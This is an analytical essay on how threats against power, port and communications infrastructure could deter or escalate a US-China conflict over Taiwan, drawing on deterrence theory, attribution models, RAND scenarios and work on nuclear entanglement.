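# Holding critical infrastructure at risk: deterrence and escalation between the United States and China

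## What it means to hold infrastructure at risk

If China blockaded or invaded Taiwan, the U.S. president would have to decide whether to send forces to defend the island. Moving a large force across the Pacific takes weeks, during which Chinese hackers might shut down the ports that load American ships, the railways that feed those ports, or Washington's power supply. Chinese leaders would have a similar worry, because American forces could strike the power stations, ports and networks that China's cities and armed forces depend on. Both governments could answer an attack they found intolerable with nuclear weapons.

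Holding something at risk means being able to damage it, and letting that possibility influence the opponent who values it, without yet doing the damage. A counter-infrastructure threat is a threat to disable power, water, transport, communications or similar systems by cyber or physical means. Governments prepare such threats hoping to keep the other side out of a war or limit what it does in one. Analysts disagree about whether the threats work, and about how likely a blackout or a wrecked port would be to turn a crisis over Taiwan into a much larger war.

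### How failures spread

American law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health and safety. Congress adopted this definition after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and it is still in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Federal agencies sort these systems and assets into 16 sectors, and private companies own much of this infrastructure. RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, condensed the 16 sectors into seven classes in *Defending the Homeland Against Critical Infrastructure Attacks* (Kane, Webber and colleagues, 2024). The classes are communications, financial services, health care, municipal services, energy, transportation and water.

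Failures spread between these classes because each depends on what the others supply. Water pumps and railway signals need electricity, and power plants need fuel, water and working communications. Backup generators and stored supplies mask this dependence until they run out.

In one step of a hypothetical campaign that Kane and colleagues devised, an adversary's malware cuts off half of the Washington region's electricity for 72 hours in December. Many hospitals, airports and other vital sites have backup power for only about 48 hours, so they begin to fail on the third day. Utility staff can no longer monitor the water system, taps run dry, and traffic and financial systems malfunction. Hundreds of people die of cold and exposure. Much of the harm comes in the last 24 hours of the blackout, after backup power runs out, so a modest difference in how long an outage lasts can matter more than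 how many homes lose power.

Nobody has measured these outcomes. Kane and colleagues wrote them, though they built the campaign from real incidents. When criminals hit the Colonial Pipeline with ransomware in 2021, drivers on the US east coast panicked and bought up gasoline, and their buying caused a fuel shortage that the attack had not directly produced. No adversary has combined such attacks on the scale that the campaign assumes.

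### Deterrence and its targets

Deterrence by punishment means discouraging an action by threatening to harm whoever takes it, as when a government promises to retaliate for an attack on its power grid. Deterrence by denial means discouraging an action by making it unlikely to succeed, as when a government stockpiles spare transformers.

In a Taiwan crisis, Washington would try to deter an invasion while Beijing tried to deter American intervention, and both would try to deter attacks on their own territory. A threat might work for one of these aims and fail for another. CISAC's *Event Recap* (2025) summarizes a Stanford lecture in which Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, said that a government must decide whom it wants to deter, and from what, before it can choose the means. Neuberger wanted the United States to harden its systems and to announce that it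 would retaliate for mass disruption. Hardening may be slow. On a Lawfare podcast, Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security company SentinelOne, doubted that some of the organizations Chinese hackers have entered could achieve deterrence by denial within a decade.

Deterrence aims to keep an opponent from starting something. Compellence, a term from the economist Thomas Schelling, aims to make an opponent act or stop acting. For example, Beijing could try to deter the US fleet from sailing by threatening to close American ports. If the fleet had already sailed, Beijing could try to compel it to turn back by closing the ports and promising to reopen them once it did. Compellence is usually harder because the opponent has to give way publicly. Both depend on coercive leverage, which is the ability to change an opponent's choices through the harm one could still do. An attacker who disables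 everything on the first day therefore has little leverage left.

Nuclear strategists also distinguish between targeting an opponent's society (its cities and economy) and targeting its forces. As long as both sides can count on a second strike (retaliation by forces that have survived an opponent's first attack), neither can gain by attacking first with nuclear weapons. An attack that seems to endanger those forces, or the radars and communications they rely on, is therefore more alarming than an attack on a factory. China has pledged no first use, meaning it would use nuclear weapons only after suffering a nuclear attack. The United States has made no such pledge.

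Infrastructure serves both civilians and the military, as when the same railway carries groceries and tanks. Nuclear and non-nuclear forces can also share systems, which is called entanglement, so an attack on one can look like an attack on the other.

### Thresholds and escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a RAND study for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. A threshold is a line that marks a more serious stage of the conflict. Both sides recognize some thresholds, such as the first attack on a homeland, but sometimes only one side sees the line. The study's main example of this comes from Bosnia in 1995, when NATO planners chose cruise missiles for a strike on an air-defense site because the missiles suited the job, and Serbian leaders took the choice as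 a major escalation.

Escalation can be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. It is deliberate when a government knowingly crosses a line, as Germany did in the First World War when it turned to unrestricted submarine warfare to cripple Britain's economy, a decision that helped bring the United States into the war. Escalation is inadvertent when a government does not expect its opponent to see an act as escalatory. In 1950 American-led forces pushed north through Korea without realizing that Beijing would treat the advance as grounds to fight, and Chinese troops entered the war. Escalation is accidental when it results from an event that nobody ordered or intended. In August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake, Britain raided Berlin the next night, and the exchange contributed to Germany's decision to bomb British cities.

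Each route to escalation calls for a different remedy. Threats may deter a deliberate step, but they cannot stop an opponent who does not know that the line exists, or prevent a navigation error. Attacks on infrastructure seem especially easy to misread. A Chinese officer might see closing a port as a way to delay ships, while Americans who lost their heating in the same operation would see an attack on their homeland.

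### Three purposes of an attack

An attack on infrastructure can be used to slow a military deployment, frighten the public, or bargain. Official statements often treat these purposes as one. In an assessment quoted in War on the Rocks, the U.S. director of national intelligence wrote that a Chinese strike would aim to deter military action by impeding decisions, causing panic, and interfering with the deployment of forces. But a jammed railway delays an armored brigade even if the public stays calm and the president is not deterred.

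Kane and colleagues describe a hypothetical campaign by an unnamed adversary that has invaded an American ally or partner. The campaign begins covertly. An invented extremist group called Nightfall urges attacks on electrical substations around Washington. Three attacks follow, and 500,000 people lose power for about two days in summer heat. Ransomware slows the police, fire and ambulance services. Fear and political quarreling grow until some in the administration doubt that a deployment is politically possible.

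The adversary then tries to delay the movement of U.S. forces. Malware disguised as ransomware hits the control systems of railways and seaports, and further attacks hit the companies that would lend the military ships and aircraft. Each day of delay gives the adversary more time to consolidate what it has seized. If the United States persists, the adversary attacks civilian life directly by causing the December blackout, poisoning a New Jersey water supply and closing the stock market for two days. Several thousand Americans die. Some of the public demand a forceful military response, while others want to stay out of the war.

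The adversary in this story hardly bargains. It warns against intervention at the start but never offers to stop the attacks in return for anything. To bargain, it would have to let Washington know who was responsible, what it wanted, and that the attacks would end if Washington complied. An attacker who only wants to delay ships has good reason to hide all of this and to make the failure look like a crime or a technical fault for as long as possible. Disruption can frighten people who don't know who caused it, but only if they feel its effects, and their fear may turn to anger.

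A single port can serve all three purposes. An attacker who stops its cranes can delay military cargo, worry the public by leaving shops emptier, and offer to restart the cranes in exchange for concessions. The Washington Times (2025) reported a warning from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, that the same breaches could both delay American forces and undermine popular support. Bargaining may begin well before any war. Ferren, Segal and Doshi (2026) argue in *The Cyber Gap* that China keeps dormant access to American systems to gain leverage in peacetime and cause havoc in a conflict. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn* that the simulation's organizers want Washington to prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taipei without setting off open war.

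### The means compared

An attacker can reach infrastructure through cyber access, conventional missiles and sabotage, or nuclear weapons. China already has some of the cyber access it would need through the intrusions known as Volt Typhoon. It relies on non-nuclear threats as part of what the political scientist Fiona Cunningham calls strategic substitution. Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US* (2025) summarizes an American intelligence assessment that China can also strike the United States with conventional weapons.

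| Means | Speed | Reversibility | Visibility | Certainty of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber access | Seconds to trigger, after months or years of preparation | Often reversible, but can destroy equipment | Low at first; the culprit may stay in doubt | Low |
| Conventional missiles | Minutes to hours | Repairs take weeks to years | High | High for the target, lower for the wider system |
| Sabotage | Quick to carry out, once agents are in place | Depends on spare parts | Damage is plain, the culprit often is not | Moderate |
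| Nuclear weapons | About half an hour between continents | None | Unmistakable in almost every case | Very high |

Cyber attack is the hardest of these to judge. It depends on pre-positioning, which means gaining and keeping hidden access to a network in peacetime in order to disrupt it later. To stop a pump or open a breaker, the attacker usually has to reach the operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. The attacker can lose this access at any time if a defender discovers it, patches the software or replaces a machine, and may not find out until it orders the attack.

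The belief that cyber effects are reversible is also doubtful. In the RAND campaign, the adversary attacks the grid because it thinks it can control and undo the results, but people freeze to death before the power returns. Cyberattacks can do physical damage too. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, writes in *Cyberattack on Civilian Critical Infrastructures in a Taiwan Scenario* that a 2007 test called Aurora showed how a cyberattack could damage a generator.

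Recent attacks have done much less than the scenario supposes. Ferren and Segal (2026), in *Changing China's Cyber Calculus*, describe a wave of attacks by Iran-backed hackers. In July 2026 at least 12 American states reported attacks on controllers at water utilities, and in several states operators reportedly lost control and water pressure fell. In August *The Telegraph* reported that Iranian hackers had shut down a British power plant for four days. A country can absorb disruptions of this size, but they don't show the most a better-prepared state could do.

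A missile is far more likely to destroy what it hits, but its wider effect is still uncertain because the attacker has to know which targets matter. Allied bombing planners in the Second World War struggled to find the critical points in the enemy economy, as the Congressional Research Service recounts, and the enemy worked around much of the damage. Defenders also struggle to identify the critical points in their own country. By 2006, the US government's database of key assets had grown to 77,069 entries, including petting zoos.

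There is little doubt about the damage nuclear weapons cause and, usually, little doubt about what has happened when one is used. One exception would be a detonation in space, which could disable electronics on the ground while killing few people directly. *Dangerous Thresholds* suggests that leaders might not see this as clearly crossing the nuclear threshold.

### Why the evidence is indirect

No war between the United States and China has tested any of this. There has also never been a major war between nuclear-armed states, as RAND researchers point out in a study excerpted by OODA Loop, so history offers no close parallel. If China never attacks an American port, outsiders will not know whether American threats deterred it or whether it never meant to attack. Secrecy also skews the evidence, since far more is public about Chinese access to American networks than about American access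 to Chinese ones.

Researchers therefore work from several kinds of partial evidence. Theorists reason about when a threat is credible and how it might go wrong. Official texts and military writings record what governments intend, or want others to think they intend. Inventories of missiles and warheads show what each side could do. Intrusions that defenders discover prove that an attacker had access, but not that it had decided to use it. Past wars show how power grids and populations have held up under attack, though none of those wars was fought directly between two large nuclear powers.

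Other researchers create their own evidence. In survey experiments, they describe an attack to members of the public and ask how their government should respond. In wargames, officials and experts choose the response. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, reports on an exercise at CSIS in which members of Congress weighed responses to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure. The players know that nobody will die, and it is hard to say how much that affects their choices. Tests of AI systems are the newest kind of evidence and mostly concern the means of attack. They measure how much of an intrusion software can carry out without a skilled human operator.

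## Theory: when a threat against infrastructure should deter

The theory of such threats draws on the distinction Schelling made between brute force and coercion in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Brute force takes or holds something regardless of what the opponent wants, while coercion hurts the opponent, or threatens to, so that it chooses to give way. An army can seize a port by brute force, but a government that threatens to black out a city gains nothing unless another government changes its mind.

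The power to hurt works best when held in reserve, because harm already done influences the victim only as a sample of what may follow. In 1847 American forces bombarded Veracruz until it surrendered, and Schelling thought the Mexican government had taken the bombardment as a warning by the time the Americans were bargaining over Mexico City. The victim must also believe that complying will avert the harm.

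Schelling cautioned that an attack that causes citizens pain may cause only friction for the government deciding how to respond. The bombing of London in 1940 could terrify Londoners, but to Churchill's government it meant inefficiency, because people came late to work or were afraid to go. A blackout in Washington might likewise frighten residents while the president treats it as one more obstacle to moving the fleet.

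### The bargain in numbers

Most of this fits into one inequality. Suppose the United States is deciding whether to defend Taiwan. Let G be what it would gain by intervening, C the cost of the war, D the damage from a Chinese attack on American infrastructure, and q the chance that Beijing carries out that attack if American forces intervene. Washington stays out if

q × D > G − C

If intervening brings a gain of 100 and a war cost of 60, in arbitrary units, the net gain is 40. A threat to inflict damage of 80 then deters only if q is above 0.5. This threshold changes a lot under different assumptions.

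| Assumption | Net gain from intervening | Damage threatened | Chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 80 | Above 0.5 |
| Taiwan matters more (gain of 150) | 90 | 80 | No chance is high enough |
| A short outage | 40 | 30 | No chance is high enough |
| American ships would arrive late (gain of 70) | 10 | 80 | Above 0.125 |
| The attack may come anyway (chance of 0.2) | 40 | 80 | Above 0.7 |
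| The threatened harm is nuclear war | 40 | 4,000 | Above 0.01 |

A threat to cause an outage fails to deter when the stakes are high or the outage would be short, even if the attack is certain to come. In *Swaggering in Cyberspace*, Neuman and Poznansky (2016) argue that the United States would not give up Hawaii to avoid a power blackout, but they think cyber threats could win concessions on lesser interests.

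The threat of delaying ships at American ports adds deterrence by denial to the threat of punishment. If Washington expects such delays to undermine the defense of Taiwan, a much weaker fear of blackouts is enough to keep it from intervening. The delays may be more useful to Chinese planners than the fear of blackouts.

The next row is about assurance. If Washington sees a 0.2 chance that Beijing will attack its grid even if the United States stays out, staying out lowers the risk only from q to 0.2. Deterrence now requires q to be above 0.7. Preparations that look like the opening moves of a war can therefore weaken a threat, because they suggest that complying will not prevent an attack.

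The arithmetic assumes that a government is one person with fixed values. An actual attack could change those values by making the public angrier and the war more popular. Lonergan and Poznansky (2023), in *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?*, think Chinese attempts at coercion are as likely to rally Americans as to divide them.

### Why carry out the threat?

Once American ships have sailed, Beijing's threat has failed, and Beijing must decide whether to attack anyway. Suppose an attack would be worth 20 to Beijing because it slows the ships, and American retaliation would do China 50 worth of harm. If Beijing puts the chance of retaliation at 0.6, the expected harm is 30, which exceeds the gain of 20, so Beijing does better by holding back. If Washington can make the same calculation, q falls towards zero and the threat never deters.

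To rule out threats that a player would have no reason to carry out, game theorists look for a subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies that each player would still want to follow at every later stage of the game. Vonk, Kononova and colleagues (2026) apply this test to a simulated cyberattack on infrastructure in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling*, and so exclude any attack that would not benefit the attacker.

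One way to make the threat believable is to choose targets whose loss would help the attacker in the war itself. If slowing the ships is worth 40 to Beijing instead of 20, it gains by attacking even after deterrence has failed. But the more useful the attack is militarily, the more Washington should expect it whatever it decides, perhaps before it has decided anything. This weakens any assurance that restraint would prevent the attack.

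Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) offered another answer, the threat that leaves something to chance. A government that would never choose nuclear war can still take steps that might start one, because it may lose control of events. The opponent only has to believe that the danger is real, not that the government would deliberately carry out the threat. In the last row of the table, a risk just above 1 in 100 is enough.

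The side making the threat runs the same risk, though. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay 2016) compares such crises to the game of Chicken, in which neither driver can press the other without making a crash more likely. Gartzke and Lindsay find the logic awkward, since leaders too frightened to risk nuclear war cannot convincingly threaten to risk it. An attack on a power grid could create this kind of shared risk between China and the United States if both feared it would escalate.

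Strategists around 1960 also asked whether a government could carry out a small part of its threat and keep the rest in reserve. *Limited Strategic War* (1962), a collection edited by Klaus Knorr and Thornton Read, explored wars in which nuclear powers would strike a few targets at a time to show resolve. Herman Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965) described escalation as a ladder of 44 rungs and placed exemplary attacks on property one rung below exemplary attacks on people.

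Shutting down the cranes at one port would be a much milder version of the same idea. Threatening to do this is more credible than threatening to black out the whole country, because the attacker would risk less retaliation and could still threaten the ports left working. But the two sides have not agreed on what counts as an equal response. If China shut down an American port, Washington might consider disabling a Chinese power station proportionate, while Beijing might see it as escalation.

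### To reveal or conceal

The argument so far has assumed that Washington knows D. Hidden access to a network breaks that assumption, because the access can't deter a victim who doesn't know about it, and revealing it helps the victim remove it. The title of Green and Long's *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) comes from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but doesn't tell the Americans. The Soviets could have announced the machine without making it less effective, but revealing a secret route into a power company's network might make that route less useful.

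Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. A warning detailed enough to convince the victim also lets the victim fix the fault, while a vague warning looks like a bluff. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but vendors patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. Nuclear missiles don't have this problem, because an enemy that knows all about them still can't count on stopping every one. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that cyber operations are more useful for winning a conflict than for warning an adversary.

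Green and Long propose that a state deciding whether to reveal a secret capability should ask whether it is unique and how easily the opponent could counter it. They think the United States hid an alleged program for jamming Soviet nuclear command, known as Canopy Wing, because the Soviets could have closed the gaps it exploited fairly easily. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration revealed that it had been intercepting Soviet air-defense radio. That ability was hardly unique, and the Soviet air-defense bureaucracy was likely to resist the overhaul needed to block it. Green and Long's later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, predicts that states are more likely to signal a secret capability when it can be duplicated and when the opponent's ability to counter it is in doubt.

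An attacker may lose less by revealing its access to small American utilities than was lost when Stuxnet was revealed. A water company with no security staff could take months to act on a warning, and an attacker that loses access to one such company can probably break into another.

A state can also show what a capability does while hiding how it works. Holmes (2020) recommends this in *Article Review 145*, on Green and Long's article, and argues that a state need not choose between revealing and concealing. The United States apparently did both in the 1980s, when it let Soviet intelligence learn that stealth aircraft were real while feeding it false details about them. A hacker could try something similar by briefly opening a breaker at one substation, though investigators would then start looking for how the hacker got in.

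Neuman and Poznansky suggest that an attacker with many ways into an adversary's systems should give one up by privately sending the other government a demand and directions to a hidden flaw. The disclosure shows that the sender is skilled, that it can give up a valuable weapon, and, if the flaw is in a regional power system, that it cares a great deal about the dispute. Because the message is private and nothing has been damaged, the other government can also give way without public humiliation. The scheme might backfire if that government misreads the message, or if the disclosed flaw leads investigators to the attacker's other ways in.

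*Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a CSIS report by Jensen, identifies three situations that could lead a state to reveal a secret capability during a crisis. Revealing it might substitute for direct military action, reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or make up for weakness on the battlefield. China could face any of these situations over Taiwan.

Sometimes others reveal a state's cyber capabilities. Gartzke and Lindsay think the United States probably gained some deterrent reputation from the exposure of Stuxnet and Edward Snowden's leaks, although officials wanted neither disclosure. China may have gained in the same way when American agencies publicized its intrusions. It lost some access with each discovery, but Americans had reason to suspect that other intrusions remained undetected.

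### Access that can vanish

How much access remains depends on how fast defenders find it. Suppose a hidden foothold in a network has a 90 percent chance of surviving any given month. Its chance of lasting a year is 0.9 to the twelfth power, or about 0.28. If Beijing had only that foothold, q could be no higher than 0.28 by the end of the year, however determined Beijing was. The threat in the starting case would then fail, because it needed q to be above 0.5.

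With ten independent footholds, at least one is much more likely to survive the year. Each has a 0.72 chance of disappearing, so the chance that all ten disappear is about 0.04, and the chance that at least one survives is about 0.96. But if the threatened damage requires five footholds at once, the chance that at least five survive is about 0.12.

Independence is the assumption most likely to be wrong, because an intruder often uses the same tools and software flaws in many places. If all ten footholds depend on one flaw, and defenders have a 10 percent chance of finding it each month, the footholds survive or are lost together, and the chance that any survive twelve months falls back to 0.28. The attacker does far worse if each foothold runs its own 10 percent risk and any discovery exposes the other nine, because every extra foothold then increases the risk to all of them. All ten would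 have to stay hidden for twelve months, which has a chance of about 3 in a million.

This arithmetic does not account for intruders replacing the access they lose, and the true monthly rate is not public. An attacker that chooses the date of a war can renew its access shortly beforehand and needs it to last only weeks. Perishability therefore weakens a standing threat, which is meant to deter at any moment for years, more than it weakens a planned surprise attack. It may also tempt an attacker to use its access before losing it, a danger that belongs to the theory of escalation.

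### Who did it?

Deterrence by punishment also requires the victim to know whom to punish. In the simplest account, the expected punishment is the penalty multiplied by the chance of identifying the culprit, so a 50 percent chance halves it. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that the problem is larger when several states might be guilty.

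In their model, at most one potential attacker gets an opportunity to strike. The defender then receives an imperfect signal, which may miss an attack, indicate one that never happened or point to the wrong state. The defender retaliates against a suspect only if it is confident enough of the suspect's guilt, because it is worse off if it punishes an innocent state. Each potential attacker weighs its gain from attacking against how much an attack would raise its chance of suffering retaliation.

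When one state attacks more often, the defender suspects it more and everyone else less, so the others attack more too. For example, Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses to disrupt the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics, according to American authorities. North Korea was already a plausible suspect after hacking Sony Pictures.

Better detection usually helps, but Baliga and colleagues give an example in which it makes matters worse. Iran faces possible cyberattacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure of the culprit. At first it misses a third of the attacks from each. A detected attack that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, and one that looks Israeli has about a 76 percent chance of being Israeli, so Iran retaliates in both cases. When given the chance to attack, Israel does so 80 percent of the time and Saudi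 Arabia 50 percent.

Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it had been missing, but they look like Saudi attacks. Because it can no longer trust the Saudi signal, Iran stops retaliating against it, and Saudi Arabia starts attacking at every opportunity. The additional Saudi attacks make the Israeli signal less reliable too, reducing its accuracy to 67 percent. Iran stops retaliating altogether, and both attack probabilities rise to 1.

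Seeking too much certainty can backfire in a similar way. If American analysts discover code that only North Korean hackers use, they may doubt North Korea's guilt whenever that code is missing. Baliga and colleagues conclude that a defender that can commit in advance should retaliate more after some signals and perhaps less after the most ambiguous ones. In an interview with MIT News, Wolitzky warned that always blaming Russia and China would give North Korea and Iran impunity.

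How much of this applies to Taiwan depends on the purpose of the attack. A state that wants concessions has to identify itself because, as Gartzke (2013) argues in *The Myth of Cyberwar*, the target cannot surrender to an unknown attacker. If Beijing demanded that the fleet turn back and the port of Los Angeles then stopped working, Americans would have little doubt about who was responsible. The model fits better when an outage comes without a demand during a tense week, and Russia or a criminal gang could be using the suspicion of China to avoid blame.

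The model also assumes that the defender wants to retaliate once it is sure who attacked. That is doubtful when the opponent has nuclear weapons, so the threat of punishment could be weak even with perfect attribution.

### Three views of deterrence in cyberspace

Some scholars and officials think deterrence can work despite these difficulties if governments stop expecting it to resemble nuclear deterrence. Joseph Nye's *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) lists four ways to discourage an attack: punishment, denial, mutual economic dependence and norms. On this view, Beijing might spare the American grid partly because crippling the American economy would also hurt China. None of the four has to stop every intrusion, as long as together they prevent the worst attacks.

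The Defense Science Board's 2017 task force on cyber deterrence relied more on punishment. It judged that for at least a decade Russia and China would be able to do more damage to American infrastructure than the United States could prevent. It therefore wanted Washington to threaten things that Russian and Chinese leaders value, and to protect enough cyber, conventional and nuclear forces from hacking to carry out the threat. Retaliation does not have to be a cyberattack, so it could be open and have lasting effects even if the attack that provoked it was covert and its effects were temporary.

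Borghard and Lonergan (2023), in *Deterrence by denial in cyberspace*, agree that some of the skepticism about cyber deterrence is misplaced, but think it should not be modeled on nuclear-style punishment. The simulation by Vonk and colleagues gives them some support. It compared five ways of discouraging a cyberattack on infrastructure across 1,000 variants. Threatening messages and offensive cyber operations were among the best measures in some variants and among the worst in others, because they do nothing to limit the damage if the attacker goes ahead. The measure that most often ranked first was keeping a hostile state's technology out of the market, which makes an attack harder and less harmful. The inputs came from published research and the estimates of seven analysts, some junior, so the ranking is closer to organized opinion than to evidence about real attackers.

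Skeptics think cyber threats are a poor tool for coercion. Gartzke argues that the ability to do harm is a bad predictor of attack, since almost any driver could run over a pedestrian and almost none do. A better predictor is whether harm gets the attacker something it wants. Gartzke adds in Lawfare that temporary damage serves no purpose unless the attacker follows it with something else. A two-day blackout in California might help an invasion fleet already at sea, but would achieve little on its own.

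Borghard and Lonergan (2017), in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace*, are also skeptical of cyber coercion, though their later article shows that one can doubt coercion and still believe in denial. Lonergan and Poznansky point out that coercion by other means, including sanctions and bombing, often fails too. They add that a government that chooses a cyber threat because it demands little may reveal how little it is willing to sacrifice. Even so, they expect that China might try cyber coercion, because it has few other ways to reach the American homeland directly. An attempt would therefore be weak evidence that Beijing expected to succeed.

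The third school rejects deterrence as the frame for cyber competition. Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett developed cyber persistence theory, which starts from the fact that networks keep rival states in constant contact. As Lonergan (2022) summarizes the argument, this contact defeats deterrence, so states should operate continuously to shape the contest in their favor. Through repeated moves and countermoves, they may reach a shared understanding of what is acceptable, which the theory calls agreed competition. Intrusions have continued through years of warnings and indictments, which counts strongly in the theory's favor. Washington has since adopted parts of the theory.

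Much of the disagreement about deterrence goes away once we distinguish gaining access to infrastructure from using that access. In *Can Chinese Cyber Operations Be Deterred, with Dakota Cary* (Lostri, Cary and Patja, 2024), Cary argues that the United States cannot deter Chinese military hackers from entering its infrastructure, because their job is to give their leaders options. The leaders still have to decide whether to use those options. Cary wants American analysts to work out when in a crisis the leaders would make that decision, since deterring an attack before a war requires different tools from deterring one during a war.

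Peacetime behavior can't show which school is right, because each can explain why China has kept access to American infrastructure without causing a large blackout. Believers in deterrence may credit American threats, skeptics may say that Beijing is saving its access for a war in which it would be useful, and persistence theorists expect a steady struggle over access anyway.

The theories would be easier to tell apart in a crisis. If cyber threats can deter, we should expect Beijing to find some way to show Washington what it could do and offer to refrain, and to act more cautiously if American defenses were stronger or American threats clearer. If the skeptics are right, the first sign of an attack would more likely be a failure at a port or railway, without warning or demands, timed to help Chinese forces. Persistence theory, which puts more weight on the months before a crisis, predicts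 that threats of punishment will barely change the rate of intrusion, and that the state that has kept removing its rival from its own networks and regaining access to its rival's will enter the crisis with the advantage.

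## Theory: how such threats could cause unintended escalation

An attack on infrastructure can cause a larger war that nobody intended only if several things go wrong in a row. If each of four steps has a 50 percent chance, the whole sequence has about a 6 percent chance, and a single unlikely step makes it far less likely. Scholars have described five such sequences that could occur between China and the United States, and they disagree mainly about the least likely step in each.

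### Using access before losing it

Hidden access to a network is easier to lose during a crisis, because defenders expect an attack and search harder for intruders. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, Healey and Jervis (2020) suggest that this could tempt a government to strike early. Each side comes to expect war, fears that the other will close its security gaps or attack first, and decides to act while it still can. They compare this pressure to the pressure that mobilization timetables created in 1914.

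Suppose that attacking now is worth 30 to Beijing if war is coming anyway, because by then it would have lost the access. The attack costs Beijing 100 if it starts a war that diplomacy would have prevented. If p is the chance that war is coming anyway, attacking early pays when

p × 30 > (1 − p) × 100

This requires p to be above 0.77. If the access is worth 100, p only has to be above 0.5.

The weakest step in this argument is therefore the belief that war is almost certain. Leaders who still hope to avoid a war do better to lose their access than to attack while they have it. But each side's precautions may make the other think war is more likely, and boasting about offensive power makes this worse. Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND strategist, warned in the 1950s that American bombers based near the Soviet Union invited a surprise attack because they were both threatening and easy to destroy.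 Healey and Jervis see a similar danger when a country advertises its offensive cyber power while its own networks remain poorly defended.

### Mistaking spying for preparation

Hackers who plan to disrupt a network usually have to spend months inside it learning how it works, and spies do much the same. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, examine what could happen if a government found such an intruder during a Chinese-American crisis. The kind of system breached hints at the intruder's purpose, since a power station's control systems hold fewer secrets than an email server and make a better target for sabotage. But an intruder can switch from spying to sabotage without the defender noticing. There is some evidence that the hackers who blacked out part of Ukraine in 2015 began by spying.

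Chinese hackers might enter an American military network to gather intelligence. If defenders found them during a crisis, American leaders might assume that an attack was coming and use force to forestall it. They might fear that their weapons would fail later, act out of anger, or decide without consulting the specialists who know that such intrusions are routine. Beijing could do little to reassure them, because it would want to keep its other intrusions secret and could break any promise not to attack.

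During a confrontation with Iraq in 1998, hackers got into the US military's logistics and communications networks. The general in charge of information operations worried that the hackers, who turned out to be teenagers, could disrupt a deployment.

The doubtful step in this theory is that alarmed leaders would use force. They can instead disconnect the affected machines, decide that the threat is bluster, or take it seriously and still conclude that a war would be worse. Buchanan and Cunningham conclude only that the risk "cannot be dismissed". They could not test the theory against a real crisis, because the last serious one between the two countries, a collision between military aircraft in 2001, happened before either had developed offensive cyber forces.

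### Entanglement with nuclear forces

The same discovery would be more frightening in a network that serves nuclear forces. The Carnegie Endowment's *Entanglement* describes three ways nuclear and non-nuclear forces become entangled. A missile or aircraft may be able to carry either kind of warhead, the forces may share bases and support, and non-nuclear weapons may threaten nuclear forces or the systems that command them. Civilian infrastructure matters because nuclear command may depend on it. During the Cold War, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3*, the US Air Force worried about attacks on the telephone network and the power grid as well as on command centers. The same essay objects that military plans to attack an enemy's communications still do not account for the escalation that might follow.

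If China disabled a satellite to cut off American ships near Taiwan, and that satellite also carried orders to nuclear forces, the attack could lead to nuclear war in two ways described in Acton's *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018). In the first, "misinterpreted warning", Washington mistakes the attack for the start of a nuclear strike. In the second, the "damage-limitation window", Washington fears losing the systems it would need to destroy Chinese nuclear missiles before launch or intercept them in flight, so it is tempted to act while it still has them, even if it understands that China has only conventional aims. Acton later added that malware aimed at conventional forces could accidentally spread to nuclear-related systems, and that one side could blame the other for a third party's attack.

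*Would China Go Nuclear?* (Talmadge 2017) argues that American conventional attacks could destroy some of the forces China needs for a second strike. During a war, Chinese leaders might reasonably fear that the United States was trying to disarm them, and see limited nuclear use as their least bad option. Similarly, a War on the Rocks article about American access to Russia's grid asked whether Washington would risk Moscow interpreting a power cut as the prelude to a preemptive strike.

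The decision to use a nuclear weapon is the weakest step in all these versions. Dennis Blair, a former commander of American forces in the Pacific, put the odds of a nuclear exchange with China at "somewhere between nil and zero". In Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018), a reply to another of Talmadge's articles, Blair complained that Talmadge ignored how high the nuclear threshold was and assumed that Washington would open any war with a full-scale air and missile assault. If Blair is right, a limited attack on infrastructure is much less likely to cause nuclear use than a broad bombing campaign. It could still lead a government to disperse its missiles or raise its alert level, steps that require much less fear than nuclear use and might alarm the other side.

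### Effects that spread

An attack can also do far more damage than the attacker intended, and the victim then responds to the damage it suffered. *What Do We Know About Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises?* (Fischerkeller 2022) draws on work by Henry Farrell and Charles Glaser to explain why cyber effects are hard to predict. The attacker may not understand a complex system well enough to predict what happens when part of it fails. Malware may spread across connected networks, some of which serve both civilians and the military. Physical damage can also cascade, as when an attack on a small local grid brings down the connected regional grid.

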